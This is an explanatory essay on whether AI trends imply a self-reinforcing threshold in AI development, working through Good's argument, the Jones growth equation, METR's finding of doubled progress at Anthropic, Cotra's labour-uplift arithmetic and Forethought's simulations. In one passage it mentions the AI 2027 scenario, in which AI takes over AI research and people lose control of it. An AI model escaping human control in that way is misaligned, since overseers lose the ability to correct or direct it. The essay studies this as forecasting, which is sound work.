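# Whether AI trends imply a self-reinforcing threshold in AI development

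## What a self-reinforcing threshold is, and why a trend line alone does not show one

A self-reinforcing threshold in AI development is a level of capability beyond which AI systems contribute so much to AI research that progress keeps speeding up, even if nobody adds chips or hires more researchers. The idea dates from the 1960s. It has become a practical question because AI systems now write code and run experiments at the companies that build them, and because measures of AI capability have risen steadily for years. Some forecasters extrapolate these trends and conclude that such a threshold is near.

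AI could become very capable and speed up research without reaching a self-reinforcing threshold, because a technology can improve quickly, and help with its own improvement, without improving at an ever-increasing rate. Engineers have used computers to design computers for decades. Whether AI reaches such a threshold depends on how much each gain in AI adds to the next one, and a chart of capability against time doesn't show that.

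### Good's argument

The best-known argument for a threshold comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

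The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) rebuilt this argument step by step in *The Singularity*. In his version, the first machine more intelligent than its maker can build a machine more intelligent than itself, which can do the same in turn, and a long enough series of such steps ends far above the human level. The argument depends mainly on an assumption Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Good took this for granted, but it may be false. In Chalmers's own example, a 10 per cent gain in intelligence yields only a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine still designs a better one, as Good said it would, but the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent, however long the series runs.

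Good's argument also leaves out how long each machine takes to design. If each machine has twice the ability of its predecessor but takes three times as long to design, ability grows without limit while the rate of progress falls.

Good may have meant only that progress would be very fast. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, had already described a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby, which people would educate, teach about its own construction and ask to design a better successor. He expected an "explosive" development in science at that stage, which a note to the essay explains as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". Progress could be that fast and still run at a constant pace. An editor of the volume added, in brackets at the end, that some scientific problems might be so intractable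 that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make progress on them.

Chalmers raises a further difficulty about what to measure. If a score runs 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 over successive machines, its base-2 logarithm runs 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. Progress accelerates on the first scale and is steady on the second, so talk of acceleration means little until someone specifies the scale.

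### The quantities involved

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by starting from the amount of computing that training requires. It defines *algorithmic efficiency*, written A, as the inverse of the computing needed to train a system to a given level of capability, so A doubles when a better training method reaches the same level with half the computing. As a simple gauge, the paper uses the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on its basic task of predicting text. Better algorithms cut that time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 each year.

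*Effective compute* is physical compute multiplied by A. A company that doubles both its chips and A has four times the effective compute. *Research effort*, written R, is the total input to improving the algorithms: human researchers, AI systems that do research work, and the compute that both use for experiments.

Two other measures track what AI systems can do. The *time horizon*, from the evaluation organisation METR, is the length of task that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50 per cent. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes to do the work. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale. Cunningham and colleagues note that 16 ECI points separate Claude Opus 4.8 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. They also find that ECI rises by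 about 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of training compute, or roughly 4.5 points per doubling. A straight line on the ECI chart therefore corresponds to exponential growth in effective compute.

Whether exponential growth counts as acceleration depends partly on how the word is defined. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, distinguishes absolute growth, in which a step from 2 to 4 is larger than a step from 1 to 2, from relative growth, in which the two steps are equal. Exponential growth accelerates only in the absolute sense. The dispute over a threshold is about whether relative growth also accelerates, meaning that the percentage rate rises and each doubling takes less time than the last.

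### The growth equation

Most recent models of the feedback loop borrow an equation from the economist Charles Jones, who used a version of it in 1995 to explain how research raises productivity across an economy. Applied to AI, it reads:

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

The left-hand side is how fast algorithmic efficiency improves. The constant δ sets how productive research is overall, and the argument depends on the two exponents.

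The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls this the stepping-on-toes effect, where twice as many researchers working at the same time achieve less than twice as much because they repeat each other's work and have to coordinate. If λ is 0.5, a company must quadruple its research effort to double its rate of discovery.

The exponent β represents ideas getting harder to find, which Ord calls fishing out. Thorstad uses the same image, in which the first fish caught in a pond are near the surface and easily fooled, and those left are deeper and shrewder. If β were zero, a constant effort would raise A by a constant percentage each month. If β = 1, the exponent on A is zero, so a constant effort adds a constant *amount* to A, and each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

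Now divide both sides by A, to get the percentage growth rate of A:

(dA/dt)/A = δ · R^λ · A^(−β)

Suppose research effort grows at a steady rate g_R, and write g_A for the growth rate of A. Growing effort pushes the right-hand side up at the rate λ·g_R. The rising difficulty of ideas pulls it down at the rate β·g_A. The growth of A holds steady when the two cancel, that is, when

g_A = (λ/β) · g_R = r · g_R

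The ratio r = λ/β is the *returns to research*. The growth rate of A also tends to return to r·g_R. If A grows faster than that, ideas get harder to find faster than research effort expands, and growth slows; if A grows more slowly, growth speeds up.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, defines r more intuitively, as the number of times AI software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. The two definitions agree when effort grows at a steady rate, because cumulative effort then grows at the same rate.

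This derivation holds whether r is above or below 1. If research effort doubles every year, algorithmic efficiency doubles twice a year when r = 2 and once every two years when r = 0.5. Both trends are straight lines on a logarithmic chart, one steeper than the other. In both cases, progress would slow if effort stopped growing.

### What a straight line conceals

Computer chips are the clearest historical case. Under Moore's law, hardware capacity doubled about every two years for decades. Thorstad, citing work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, points out that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. The trend line stayed straight because the industry kept adding labour and capital. The line alone shows neither the fall in productivity nor the growth in these inputs.

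Thorstad offers Moore's law as a reason to doubt that AI progress will accelerate. It is a good warning about trend lines, but weaker evidence about r than it may seem. Over 43 years, research effort increased eighteen-fold, or a little over four doublings, while capacity doubled about 21 times, which puts r at roughly 5. Ideas got much harder to find, but r was still far above 1. Even so, Moore's law did not accelerate, because people did most of the research, and better chips supplied little of the effort that produced the next chips.

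The same ambiguity affects AI. Suppose that A triples every year. If research effort has been doubling every year, r is about 1.6; if it has been tripling, r is 1; and if it has been growing fivefold, r is about 0.7. The same trend in A is therefore compatible with either runaway progress or stagnation, depending on how fast research effort has grown, which a chart of A does not show.

Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that total staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. Estimates of algorithmic progress at the frontier range from about 2.5-fold to tenfold a year. Inputs and output have thus grown at broadly similar rates. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) report that published estimates of r lie on both sides of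 1, with very wide uncertainty.

An upward bend in the line would settle the matter only if the inputs had not bent upward too. If a company goes from doubling its research effort every year to doubling it every six months, A will speed up without any feedback from AI. Even a real feedback loop can run out. Both sides of the debate use human population as an example. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) lists its doublings: about 1,100 years to go from 200 million to 400 million, then 660 years, 140, 60 and 40, which brought the total to 6.4 billion in 2000. More people farmed more land and found better ways to farm it, and the extra food fed more people. Thorstad points to a famous 1960 model that extended the accelerating curve and arrived at an infinite population by 2026. Demographers now expect the total to level off at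 around 11 billion by 2100.

### When AI supplies the research effort

The picture changes once AI systems do the research themselves, because R then rises as A rises. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* works through the extreme case, in which AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips. If the chips stay the same and the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort is then the stock of compute, c, multiplied by efficiency:

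R = c · A

Put this into the growth equation, and the percentage growth rate of A becomes

(dA/dt)/A = δ · c^λ · A^(λ−β)

Whether growth speeds up or slows down now depends only on the sign of λ − β, which is positive exactly when r is greater than 1. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises, so efficiency keeps improving but each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant and A grows exponentially. If r is above 1, the growth rate rises with A and each doubling comes sooner than the last, which is *self-sustaining acceleration*.

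In a toy example from Forethought's report, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. After two months, the same hardware can run two AI researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen. Two researchers need three months to write six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write eighteen, so progress is slowing. If the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, and progress is speeding up. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, since the second doubling takes more papers than the first. The dividing line between slowing down and speeding up is where each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last, because the workforce has also doubled.

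Small differences in r compound. If β = 1 and the first doubling of A takes four months, each later doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before it. This gives the following times.

| Returns to research (r) | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 4 months | 2.3 months | 1.1 months | about 23 months |
| 1.0 | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months | 40 months |
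| 0.8 | 4 months | 7.0 months | 13.9 months | about 81 months |

Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold gain, take under two years at r = 1.2 and nearly seven at r = 0.8. The three paths are hard to tell apart early on, because the second doubling takes 3.5 months at r = 1.2, 4 months at r = 1 and 4.6 months at r = 0.8.

Setting β = 1 keeps the arithmetic simple, but with r = 1.2 it implies λ = 1.2. In Ord's account of the model, λ cannot exceed 1 because extra researchers get in each other's way. Setting λ = 1 and letting β vary gives about 25 months for r = 1.2 and 98 months for r = 0.8. The pace therefore depends on the separate values of λ and β, while r alone determines the direction.

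Progress that is "fizzling out" can still be fast. Forethought considers a case in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. Each further doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the one before, but AI software still improves about thirtyfold in a bit under a year before the slowdown has much effect.

Much of the argument depends on the step R = c·A, which is open to question in several places. A is defined by how efficiently a system can be *trained*, while the loop requires systems to become more efficient to *run*, and Epoch AI warns that estimates of training efficiency do not transfer exactly to running efficiency. The step also treats thinking as the only input to research. As Epoch AI also notes, the model overstates the feedback if progress needs large experiments and better software does not greatly reduce the resources they require. Ord, by contrast,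 objects that the equation leaves out any gain in how intelligent each AI researcher is. It describes a "labour explosion", in which more efficiency provides more AI researchers of the same quality, so he suggests treating it as something like a lower bound.

### Automation, acceleration and infinity

Writers on this subject often run together three claims that the equation keeps apart.

One claim is that AI will fully automate AI research. Cunningham and colleagues count research as automatable once AI can, on its own, make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at the same cost. People might still hold the jobs because of regulation or slow adoption. Reaching this stage could make progress much faster. Forethought guesses that the doubling time of AI software might fall from about six months to a month or two. Davidson and colleagues treat this one-time jump and any later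 acceleration as separate questions. If r is below 1, progress would slow down after the jump.

Self-sustaining acceleration is a different claim, that the growth rate of AI progress keeps rising while hardware and human staff stay fixed. Full automation does not guarantee this, as the fizzling case shows, and it is not required either. Whether progress accelerates depends on r and on φ, the elasticity of research effort with respect to A, meaning the percentage by which effort rises when A rises by one per cent. Under the simple assumption R = c·A, φ is 1. While people still do most of the work, it is lower. By the same algebra as before, progress accelerates when φ·r is greater than 1. If r were 2, a φ of just over 0.5 would be enough, and AI might reach that while people still did a substantial part of the research. If r were 0.8, φ would have to exceed 1.25, which is conceivable only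 if better algorithms made AI researchers more able as well as cheaper to run.

The third claim is that capability will go to infinity in finite time. The simple equation predicts this whenever r is above 1, but Ord shows that other accelerating equations do not. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for the third claim, while Forethought applies it to any very rapid and accelerating progress that ends well above human ability. Chalmers finds similar variation in the use of "singularity", from a strict sense that involves infinity to a core sense that requires only Good's chain of ever better machines.

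The *bootstrap point* is the level of AI capability at which self-sustaining acceleration begins. Many writers describe such a point without using that name. In the equation, it is where φ·r first rises above 1. It can therefore come before full automation, after it, or never. Reaching it does not imply that any quantity becomes infinite.

The threshold need not be a point of no return either. Both φ and r can change as AI improves, and Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which acceleration starts and then stops. For example, training a model might involve two processes that each use half the compute, with AI good at improving only one of them. Efficiency gains may accelerate for a time, but even if AI reduces the compute for that process to zero, the other process still uses as much as before, so overall efficiency only doubles.

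## The view that current trends already point to a threshold within a year or two

In November 2026 several forecasters concluded that AI had begun to speed up its own development and might far surpass human ability within a year or two. They based this on evidence that progress was accelerating rather than on a straight trend line. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and that AI probably caused most of the current acceleration. An early feedback loop would produce this kind of acceleration.

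Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the pace of progress has roughly doubled, that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop it accelerating further, and that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI) less than a year away. By full RSI he means a stage at which AI systems build their successors with less and less human involvement, and each advance brings the next one sooner. He concedes that the public models alone would also fit a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared, with the same rate of progress before and after. He thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule out that explanation because they continue the faster rise. The finding did not surprise him, since people inside the companies had long been warning that progress was speeding up.

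Outsiders cannot check part of this case because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of specific bottlenecks. METR acknowledges that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### From a doubled pace to a tenfold labour uplift

Ajeya Cotra makes the most detailed argument in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. The paper argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up human researchers by far more than a factor of two, because research labour is only one of several inputs to a better model and the others have not sped up.

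She starts from the finding that capabilities at Anthropic advanced about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the twelve months before. METR measured this on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Reading this as a doubling in the growth of effective compute assumes that a point on the index represents the same proportional gain in effective compute for the newest models as for older ones.

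Cotra then separates software from hardware. The growth rates of training compute and algorithmic efficiency add up to the growth rate of effective compute. She assumes that training compute kept growing at its old rate, which leaves software to supply all the extra growth. If software used to account for a share s of progress, and overall progress is now m times as fast, then

software speed-up = 1 + (m − 1)/s

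If m = 2, software progress must be 3 times as fast if its share was a half, and 2.5 times as fast if its share was two thirds. Cotra estimates about 2.5 to 3 times, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the overall speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain.

To get from software progress to labour, she uses a Cobb–Douglas function, a standard economic formula that multiplies inputs together after raising each to a fixed power. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally:

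software progress ∝ labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5

If experiment compute also stays on its old trend, the labour uplift must equal the square of the software speed-up. A 2- to 3-fold speed-up therefore requires a 4- to 9-fold labour uplift.

The last adjustment accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the human workforce keeps growing at roughly its old rate, so AI has to provide an ever larger uplift to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that the necessary uplift would be perhaps 10 after several months, though she calls the figure very uncertain.

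Cotra gives no formula for this adjustment, but the growth equation can be used to estimate its size. Suppose that algorithmic efficiency normally triples each year, and that software progress has run at 2.5 times its old pace for three months. Efficiency is then four and a half months ahead of schedule, or about 1.5 times its expected level. Without an adjustment for rising difficulty, the required uplift is 2.5 squared, or about 6. With the adjustment, it is about 9 if β, the exponent for rising difficulty, is 0.5, and about 14 if β is 1. After another three months at the same pace, the adjusted figures rise to about 14 and 32. Cotra's 10 is a reasonable guess, but the correct figure depends heavily on how long the acceleration has lasted.

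Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. She stresses that this is different from having ten times the staff. Ten people working on one problem get in each other's way, so she doubts that any amount of hiring could have given Anthropic this speed-up.

### How far the answer moves with the starting figure

Mowshowitz reports that METR's range for the overall speed-up is about 1.3 to 3. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The table applies Cotra's steps to several of these values, assuming that software's earlier share of progress was between half and two thirds, and leaves out the adjustment for harder ideas.

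| Overall speed-up | Software speed-up | Implied labour uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.45 to 1.6 | 2.1 to 2.6 |
| 1.4 | 1.6 to 1.8 | 2.6 to 3.2 |
| 1.7 | 2.1 to 2.4 | 4.2 to 5.8 |
| 2 | 2.5 to 3 | 6.3 to 9 |
| 3 | 4 to 5 | 16 to 25 |

The highest overall speed-up in the table is 2.3 times the lowest, but the highest uplift is about twelve times the lowest. If the overall speed-up is 1.3, AI roughly doubles what researchers get done, which is a large effect but far below Cotra's tenfold figure. The uplift exceeds her figure if the overall speed-up is 3.

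The other assumptions matter less but still affect the result. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that gives labour an exponent of 0.55 and compute 0.45. With those weights, a doubled overall pace implies an uplift of 5.3 to 7.4, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. Under Cotra's equal weights, the required uplift would halve to between 3.1 and 4.5 if Anthropic also raised its experiment compute to twice the trend level. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that such an increase is likely, because a company has good reason to give its researchers more compute when they become more productive.

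### Cotra's extrapolation to superintelligence

Cotra also believes that Anthropic has already crossed a threshold in its own safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company crosses this threshold when progress runs at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the reason. A company could cross it and then continue at a constant, doubled pace for years, whereas progress would keep accelerating beyond a bootstrap point.

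Cotra's argument for continued acceleration is a short extrapolation, which Häggström (2026) quotes in full in *Crunch time is now more than ever*. About a year's worth of AI progress took AI from modestly affecting the pace of research to doubling it. At the new pace, another year's worth takes six months, and the pace doubles again. The next doubling takes three months, and the one after that six weeks. The series 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … adds up to 12 months, so on paper capability becomes infinite within a year. Cotra doesn't expect this literally, because she accepts that software efficiency has a ceiling, but she thinks the ceiling is so far above today's level that the process would reach what she calls extreme superintelligence first.

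The timing depends on what counts as a year's worth of progress. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, estimates that ECI scores rose by about two years' worth over the period in question, as expected from a year at double speed. If the pace doubles only after two years' worth of progress at the old rate, the next doubling takes one year and the whole series of doublings takes two years. Cotra's calculation of twelve months holds the pace fixed within each step. If the pace rose smoothly instead, the result would be about nine months.

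By Cotra's own formulas, the extrapolation requires a labour uplift of between 30 and 49 six months from now, when progress would be four times the old pace. Three months later, at eight times the old pace, the uplift would have to be between 132 and 225. These figures are again based on experiment compute staying on trend, and they do not account for new ideas getting harder to find. Cotra thinks it is reasonable to expect uplift to rise by default, since better AI systems should automate more of the work. But it would have to rise very quickly for the extrapolation to hold, and researchers who have to wait for experiments to finish may gain little from thinking faster.

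The extrapolation also assumes much of what is in dispute. Equal amounts of progress can keep doubling the pace only if the feedback already outweighs the rising difficulty of finding ideas and continues to do so (φ·r > 1 in the growth equation). The past year's progress does not establish this, because staff and hardware were growing throughout, and a single wave of automation could have doubled the pace without starting a self-sustaining process.

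### The AI Futures Project's five extrapolations

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and people lose control of it. The group's response to METR, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), is mainly about when a *superhuman AI researcher* will arrive. The group defines this as the point at which a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. All the authors now expect this in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

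The group estimates that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, slightly less than Cotra's doubling because METR attributes only about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4 per cent in even the most aggressive of the group's model forecasts. The group then extrapolated in five simple ways.

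| Method | What it extends | Superhuman AI researcher | Models feedback? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent pace of progress, in a straight line | July or September 2027 | No |
| Self-reported uplift | Staff estimates of how much AI speeds them up, exponentially | Mid-2028 | No |
| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 | No |
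| Uplift per ECI point | The growing effect of each ECI point on research | July or December 2027 | No, but the trend bends upward |
| Davidson's toy model | The feedback loop itself | Some time in 2027 | Yes |

Research taste is skill at choosing which experiments to run and interpreting their results. The forecast assumes that progress continues at its recent pace and estimates when AI's taste will be good enough to replace human researchers. The later of the two dates allows for uncertainty in the model's parameters.

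The uplift method projects what staff report about their own work. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* how they extend such figures for programmers. They subtract 1 from the uplift, because an uplift of 1 means no help, and project the doubling time of what remains. They prefer this to METR's time horizons because nobody knows what length of task corresponds to full automation of coding, or whether any finite length does. In November they warned that self-reports might be too optimistic, but also that an exponential curve might be too cautious.

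For the third method they used a chart from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which tracks how much of the company's research AI performs. Mowshowitz quotes a similar projection by the writer Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and comes close to automating all of it by the end of that year. Such a projection assumes that the last tasks will be as easy to automate as the earlier ones. If they are harder, the line will flatten before it reaches full automation.

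Each additional point on the ECI seems to multiply research output by more than the previous one did, and the ECI method extends that increase in a straight line. If the staff reports are accurate, the threshold falls in December 2027. If AI gave no meaningful help a year ago, it falls in July, because all of today's uplift must then have appeared within twelve months, making the trend steeper.

Only Davidson's toy model contains the feedback loop. It predicts superintelligence in about a year if software improvements alone are enough to keep progress accelerating. It can therefore be used to estimate how fast a self-sustaining process would run, but not whether one will occur.

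The group regards the missing feedback as a reason to take the other dates seriously. If a straight-line extrapolation reaches a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, any feedback would bring that date forward. The group's full model, which includes feedback, gives a median of February 2027 when fitted to the 1.7 figure. This is a good argument about when AI research will be automated, but not about whether progress would keep accelerating afterwards. Linch (2026) separates the two questions in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, arguing that AI could surpass people in every cognitive domain as early as 2028 or 2029 even if the doubled pace proves to be a one-time jump.

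### Whether the methods confirm one another

Five methods that use different curves point to roughly the same year, which shows that the date depends little on whether one draws a straight line, an exponential or something steeper. Their agreement is much weaker evidence that the data are reliable, because the methods reuse the same few inputs.

The research-taste method, the ECI method and the full model all use METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress. The uplift method and the December version of the ECI method use staff reports. If METR has overestimated the acceleration, or staff have overestimated their productivity, several dates shift later together. The automation chart is the most independent source, but it also comes from Anthropic and covers the same short period. None of the four trend extensions includes a check on whether another company has seen the same thing.

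The one apparent outside check on Cotra's calculation is that Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of about 12, close to the 10 she derived from the index. The two figures come from different kinds of evidence, so the match gives her result some support. But her steps give anything from about 2 to 25 across METR's range, so a result near 12 is not hard to obtain. The staff figure is also weak evidence. Tadepalli says it comes from informal Slack polls in which employees picked an emoji to show how many times faster the newest model made them, and METR itself treats these polls as very loose evidence. He suspects that asking for a multiple inflates the answers, because few people who report being 12 times as productive would describe themselves as 1,100 per cent more productive.

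Tadepalli compares this with a survey in which OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep using frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. The median answer was 30 per cent of their team's compute or 40 per cent of its headcount, which by his calculation implies an uplift of only about 1.3. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the survey measures only the gain over GPT-5.2, which was already a useful assistant. Still, the survey provides evidence from a second company, which the extrapolations lack, and it points to a much smaller effect.

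Informed people have also given separate public opinions, but these rest largely on one set of measurements. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three, in a statement that Häggström quotes. He gives METR's finding as the main recent evidence and refers readers to Cotra's article for the modelling. Linch cites METR's doubling, Cotra's tenfold uplift and the staff's twelvefold one.

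### How confident the forecasters are

Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the main conclusions. They tried to work out why their earlier model missed the acceleration but reached no firm answer.

Two weeks after the METR assessment, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He worried that some people had begun to expect superintelligence in 2027 when it was only a possibility. He pointed out that past observations are noisy and that small differences in the rate of acceleration can shift the date a great deal. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to such a researcher existed by the end of 2028. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, summarises a conversation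 in which Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave more than even odds that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. The AI researcher Ege Erdil gave about 20 per cent, and both considered the disagreement modest.

Davidson, whose toy model is among the five methods, is less confident than the group that used it. He finds the METR results strong evidence that full automation of AI research is closer than he had thought, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. Better AI now seems to supply much more research labour than he expected. He is less sure that more labour can keep speeding up progress, because a doubled pace rules out only the most extreme compute bottleneck, in which extra labour hardly helps. The same evidence would fit a limit at several times today's pace, which Davidson finds more plausible.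 Overall, he writes, it "could still go either way".

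## The view that better software alone could cross the threshold, under stated conditions

Davidson's own models leave the outcome equally open. With Daniel Eth and Thomas Houlden, he argues that once AI can do all AI research, progress might keep accelerating without any additional chips. The argument applies only after full automation, and how fast progress then becomes, and how long that lasts, depends on a few quantities that researchers can estimate only roughly.

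In Forethought's first report on the subject, Eth and Davidson argued that better software alone could cross the threshold, in answer to people who expected chips to hold back any explosion. A company can run better software on the chips it already owns, without waiting for new ones to be designed and manufactured. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that experiments need compute and that each new model may take months to train. They think neither obstacle is decisive, because better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs in the past and could keep shortening both. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the same feedback loop but adds that a shortage of training data could also slow software progress.

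### Progress after full automation

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden estimate the size of the acceleration. Their model starts when a company deploys AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which gives 900 times as much research labour. They assume that from then on compute stays fixed, nobody pauses the work to check that it is safe, and each doubling of effective compute keeps improving capability as much as it has in recent years.

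The model treats "software" as having doubled when an improvement is as useful as running twice as many AI researchers, so it counts gains in ability as well as efficiency. This deals with Ord's objection that the simple growth equation ignores how intelligent each AI researcher is, although converting ability into an equivalent number of copies takes a lot of guesswork.

Like Cotra, Davidson and Houlden combine labour, L, and experiment compute, C, in a Cobb–Douglas function:

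R = L^α · C^(1−α)

Labour grows in step with software and compute doesn't grow, so φ, the response of research effort to better software, equals α. The condition for acceleration, φ·r > 1, then becomes α·λ/β > 1. Davidson and Houlden call the left-hand side r_cog, for the returns to cognitive labour. Their median values are α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, which give r = 2.4 and r_cog = 1.2.

Three things then determine the path of progress.

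Multiplying research labour by 900 initially speeds up software progress by far less than 900 times, because researchers duplicate each other's work and share the same chips. With the median values, having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by 30^0.3, or 2.8, and having each of them think 30 times as fast multiplies it by 30^0.5, or 5.5, for a total of about 15. In a survey, five AI researchers gave estimates that imply a speed-up of about 10 when they judged the total directly and 28 when they judged each source separately. Forethought uses a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8, which is deliberately cautious because weaker AI systems will already have found many of the easy improvements. Some of this speed-up may already have happened, since the range is relative to the pace of 2020 to 2024 and, on Cotra's reading of the METR data, software at Anthropic already improves two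 to three times as fast as it did a year earlier.

After the jump, each doubling of software takes 2^(p(1/r_cog − 1)) times as long as the one before, where r_cog measures the returns to research and p = α·λ, or 0.3 at the median. If r_cog is 1.2, each doubling takes about 3.4 per cent less time than the last. The range for r_cog is 0.4 to 3.6, which implies a nearly 60 per cent chance that it starts above 1. These values come from past software progress, with several large adjustments.

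**The distance to the limits of software.** To keep software from improving without limit, Davidson and Houlden set a ceiling and reduce r_cog by a constant amount with every doubling, so that it reaches zero at the ceiling. If r_cog starts at 1.2, it falls below 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the ceiling, and progress then slows. They acknowledge that returns could instead collapse much earlier, or hold up until software is close to its limits.

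### How much room software has left

Software improvements must have some limit, since no program could make a pocket calculator reason like a leading scientist. To estimate how far away that limit is, Forethought uses human learning as a reference point. A human lifetime of learning takes roughly 10^24 calculations. If training the first AI able to automate research takes 10^28, matching human efficiency would be a 10,000-fold gain, or four orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Allowing for uncertainty, Forethought's estimate is two to six orders of magnitude.

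Human learning isn't the limit either. Davidson and Houlden list ways in which an ideal learner could beat it, with a guess at each.

| Improvement on human learning | Guessed gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Far more data for a brain of that size | 10 to 100,000 times |
| More of the data relevant to the job | 3 to 10 times |
| Better-quality data | 3 to 300 times |
| No biological constraints on wiring and signalling | 3 to 100 times |
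| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times |
| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
| Better coordination between minds | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplied together, these give 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden cut the top of the range to 10, partly because some gains may overlap and partly because 14 seemed extremely high. Adding the gap between AI and human learning brings the total to between 6 and 16. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) gave a similar earlier estimate of 9 to 17.

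All of these figures far exceed anything observed so far. The time needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold over seven years, which is less than three orders of magnitude.

### What the simulations show

Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times, drawing the parameters at random from their ranges. The results are as follows.

| Amount of AI progress | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
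|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

A year of progress here means the recent yearly gain from better software and more compute combined. Three years of such progress took AI from GPT-2 to ChatGPT. The model assumes that software supplied half of the gain, so achieving three years of progress in one year through software alone takes six years' worth of software improvement. Forethought roughly calculates that the model also gives about a 20 per cent chance of an explosion faster than the median scenario in *AI 2027*.

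The 57 per cent is not the probability of crossing a bootstrap point. If r_cog starts at 0.8 and the initial speed-up is 32, progress slows from the first day, but the first year still brings about three and a half years' worth of progress. If r_cog is 1.2 and the initial speed-up is only 2, progress accelerates, but the first year brings little more than a normal year's worth.

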